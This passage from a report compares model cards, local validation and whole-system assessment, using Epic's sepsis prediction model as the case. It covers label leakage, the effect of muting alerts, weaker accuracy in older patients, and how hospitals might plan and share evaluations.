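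Wong and colleagues recommend muting the alert for a patient once staff have responded to it, because this greatly reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm first, which mutes the alert when it would have been useful. The simulation covered one health system and used the general version of Epic's model, so other hospitals may get a different result. Still, a hospital could make a good model nearly useless by changing a setting that wouldn't appear on the model's card.

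### What each kind of check would have revealed

Duke University's "Model Facts" label shows roughly what a good card for a sepsis model looks like. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* describes a single page that lists the model's name, version and location, how the model calculates its score, its validation results, and when clinicians should not use it. The next table compares such a card with a local validation, in which a hospital runs the model on its own patients' data, and with an assessment of the whole alert system.

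| Problem | Well-filled card | Local validation | System assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis labels came from bills, and onset from clinicians' actions | Yes | Only if the hospital uses better labels | Yes, if assessors read the documents |
| Antibiotic orders were among the inputs | Yes | Not directly | Yes, if assessors read the documents |
| The model is less accurate at this hospital | A warning at most | Yes | Yes |
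| Most alerts are false | An estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Alerts arrive after staff have acted | A hint, from the label and inputs | Yes, if it compares times | Yes |
| Muting hides useful alerts | No | Only in a simulation | Yes |
| Staff ignore the alerts | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy falls over time | No | Only if repeated | Yes, if it continues after launch |

The first two rows are the best argument for cards. The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, and sepsis was defined as beginning when someone ordered antibiotics. A doctor who read this could have guessed what Kamran and colleagues would find, though not how bad it would be. One sentence on a public card could have led someone to look for the problem years earlier. Epic did give customers the formula, but a hospital buying software may not have anyone who would notice the problem in a list of inputs.

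A card could also have shown how the model's performance differed between groups of patients. Tuttle and colleagues found an overall AUC of 0.86 for version 2, but only 0.75 for patients over 69, who accounted for about half of the sepsis cases. At the threshold they used, about a third of the patients in that age group who didn't have sepsis set off an alert. These figures would be useful to a hospital with mostly elderly patients.

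Vendors' documentation has often fallen short of this standard. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, compiled 220 items from 15 reporting guidelines and checked the documentation of 12 models from a single vendor for them. The median model's documentation included 39% of the items. At least half of the documents could have included more about fairness and about reliability, including validation by outsiders.

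The problems in the last few rows appear only when people use the alerts. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that version 1 sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. From an accurate false-alarm rate, a hospital could have foreseen that this might happen, but not how its own nurses would react on a busy night. Accuracy can also change after launch. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis in which version 1's predictive value dropped significantly over time. Dutta and colleagues detected no such drift in version 2, but they followed it for less than six months.

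These checks don't necessarily show whether the alerts save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of alert systems and found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower when one was in use. A system can therefore be worth having even if many of its alerts are false. But the studies covered different products, so this result isn't evidence for Epic's system.

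Dutta and colleagues cite only one study suggesting a benefit from Epic's model. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after one organisation introduced alerts. The study compared patients before and after the change, and used billing records to identify those with sepsis. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among sepsis patients would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. A randomised trial would be much more convincing, but few hospitals could run one alone.

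### Cards and system assessments compared

The differences in the sepsis case also apply more generally:

| | Model card | System assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Object examined** | One version of a model | The model with its data, settings, staff and procedures |
| **Author** | Usually the developer | The organisation using the system, or an outside assessor |
| **Evidence** | The developer's own test results | Documents, new tests, logs, interviews and observation |
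| **Independence** | Little or none | Varies with who pays, who chooses the tests and who controls access |
| **Public access** | Usually public on model hubs, but often limited to customers for commercial products | Often confidential, though some hospitals publish their results |
| **Cost** | Less than an hour of writing if the tests already exist | From days of staff time to hundreds of thousands of dollars |
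| **Goes out of date when** | The model or the people it is used on change | Any of those change, or the staffing, settings or procedures do |
| **Comparability** | Good if developers run the same tests, which they often don't | Good for comparing options at one site, poor between sites |
| **Consequence of error** | Can mislead every organisation that relies on the card | Usually affects fewer sites, but people may trust the result more |

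The strongest argument for cards is cost, because one card for version 2 could inform all 731 hospitals that were using it in 2025. The three validations from 2026 covered 21 hospitals in total, and some of those were only testing the model. Other hospitals may have run their own tests, but unpublished results don't help anyone else. Researchers study sepsis alerts far more than most AI models, and a card may be the only information available for those other models.

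Because many hospitals can rely on the same card, a developer that overstates a model's accuracy may lead hundreds of them to make the same mistake. A hospital that makes an error in its own validation mainly harms its own patients, but its managers may be more confident in the wrong answer because they paid for the test themselves.

### Using the card to plan the assessment

A hospital can use the card to decide what to assess. If the card says that a sepsis model is for adults, a children's hospital can reject it without paying for a test. If the model is suitable, a hospital can check the card's claims.

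For example, Epic advises hospitals not to rely on version 2's first-hour scores until blood count results are available. A card can state that limitation, but how much it matters depends on how quickly the hospital can take and process blood. In Wong and colleagues' study, the share of sepsis cases that fell in this period ranged from 9.8% at Emory to 30.1% at Michigan. A hospital with Michigan's figure would need another way to spot sepsis in new arrivals, such as a check by a nurse.

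The next step is to run the model silently, so that it calculates scores but nobody sees them. Dutta and colleagues did this before their network decided whether to use version 2. The hospital can then compare its own results with the accuracy on the card, choose a threshold and estimate the number of alerts, all without putting patients at risk. If its results are far below those on the card, it can ask the vendor why, or stop before paying for a trial with staff.

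If the model passes, assessors can test the alerts on a few wards. They need to find out who receives each alert, what that person does next, how often treatment started before the alert, and whether muting hides later warnings. They should also look for problems not mentioned on the card, since Epic's accuracy figures hid the most serious fault in version 1.

After launch, the card is a record of what the vendor promised, though hospitals may soon have to request one in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals keep their own records to compare with the card, including which alerts staff overrode and how long each review took. If the vendor promised that 20% of alerts would be correct and the figure has fallen to 10%, the hospital has a reason to retrain the model or turn it off.

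Duke combines model documentation with system assessment for its sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the tool's developers give clinicians a Model Facts sheet, interview them about the tool and collect written feedback, while a committee of managers, doctors and nurses monitors whether the tool works. This is easier for Duke, which built the tool and has specialists on hand, than it would be for a small hospital using a vendor's product.

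Small hospitals could share some of the work. In Wong and colleagues' study, each health system analysed its own records in the same way and shared only the results, so no patient data left the site. A group of rural hospitals could do the same with help from one data scientist, and the vendor could add the hospitals' results to the model card. Another rural hospital could then see how the model had performed at similar hospitals before starting its own test.
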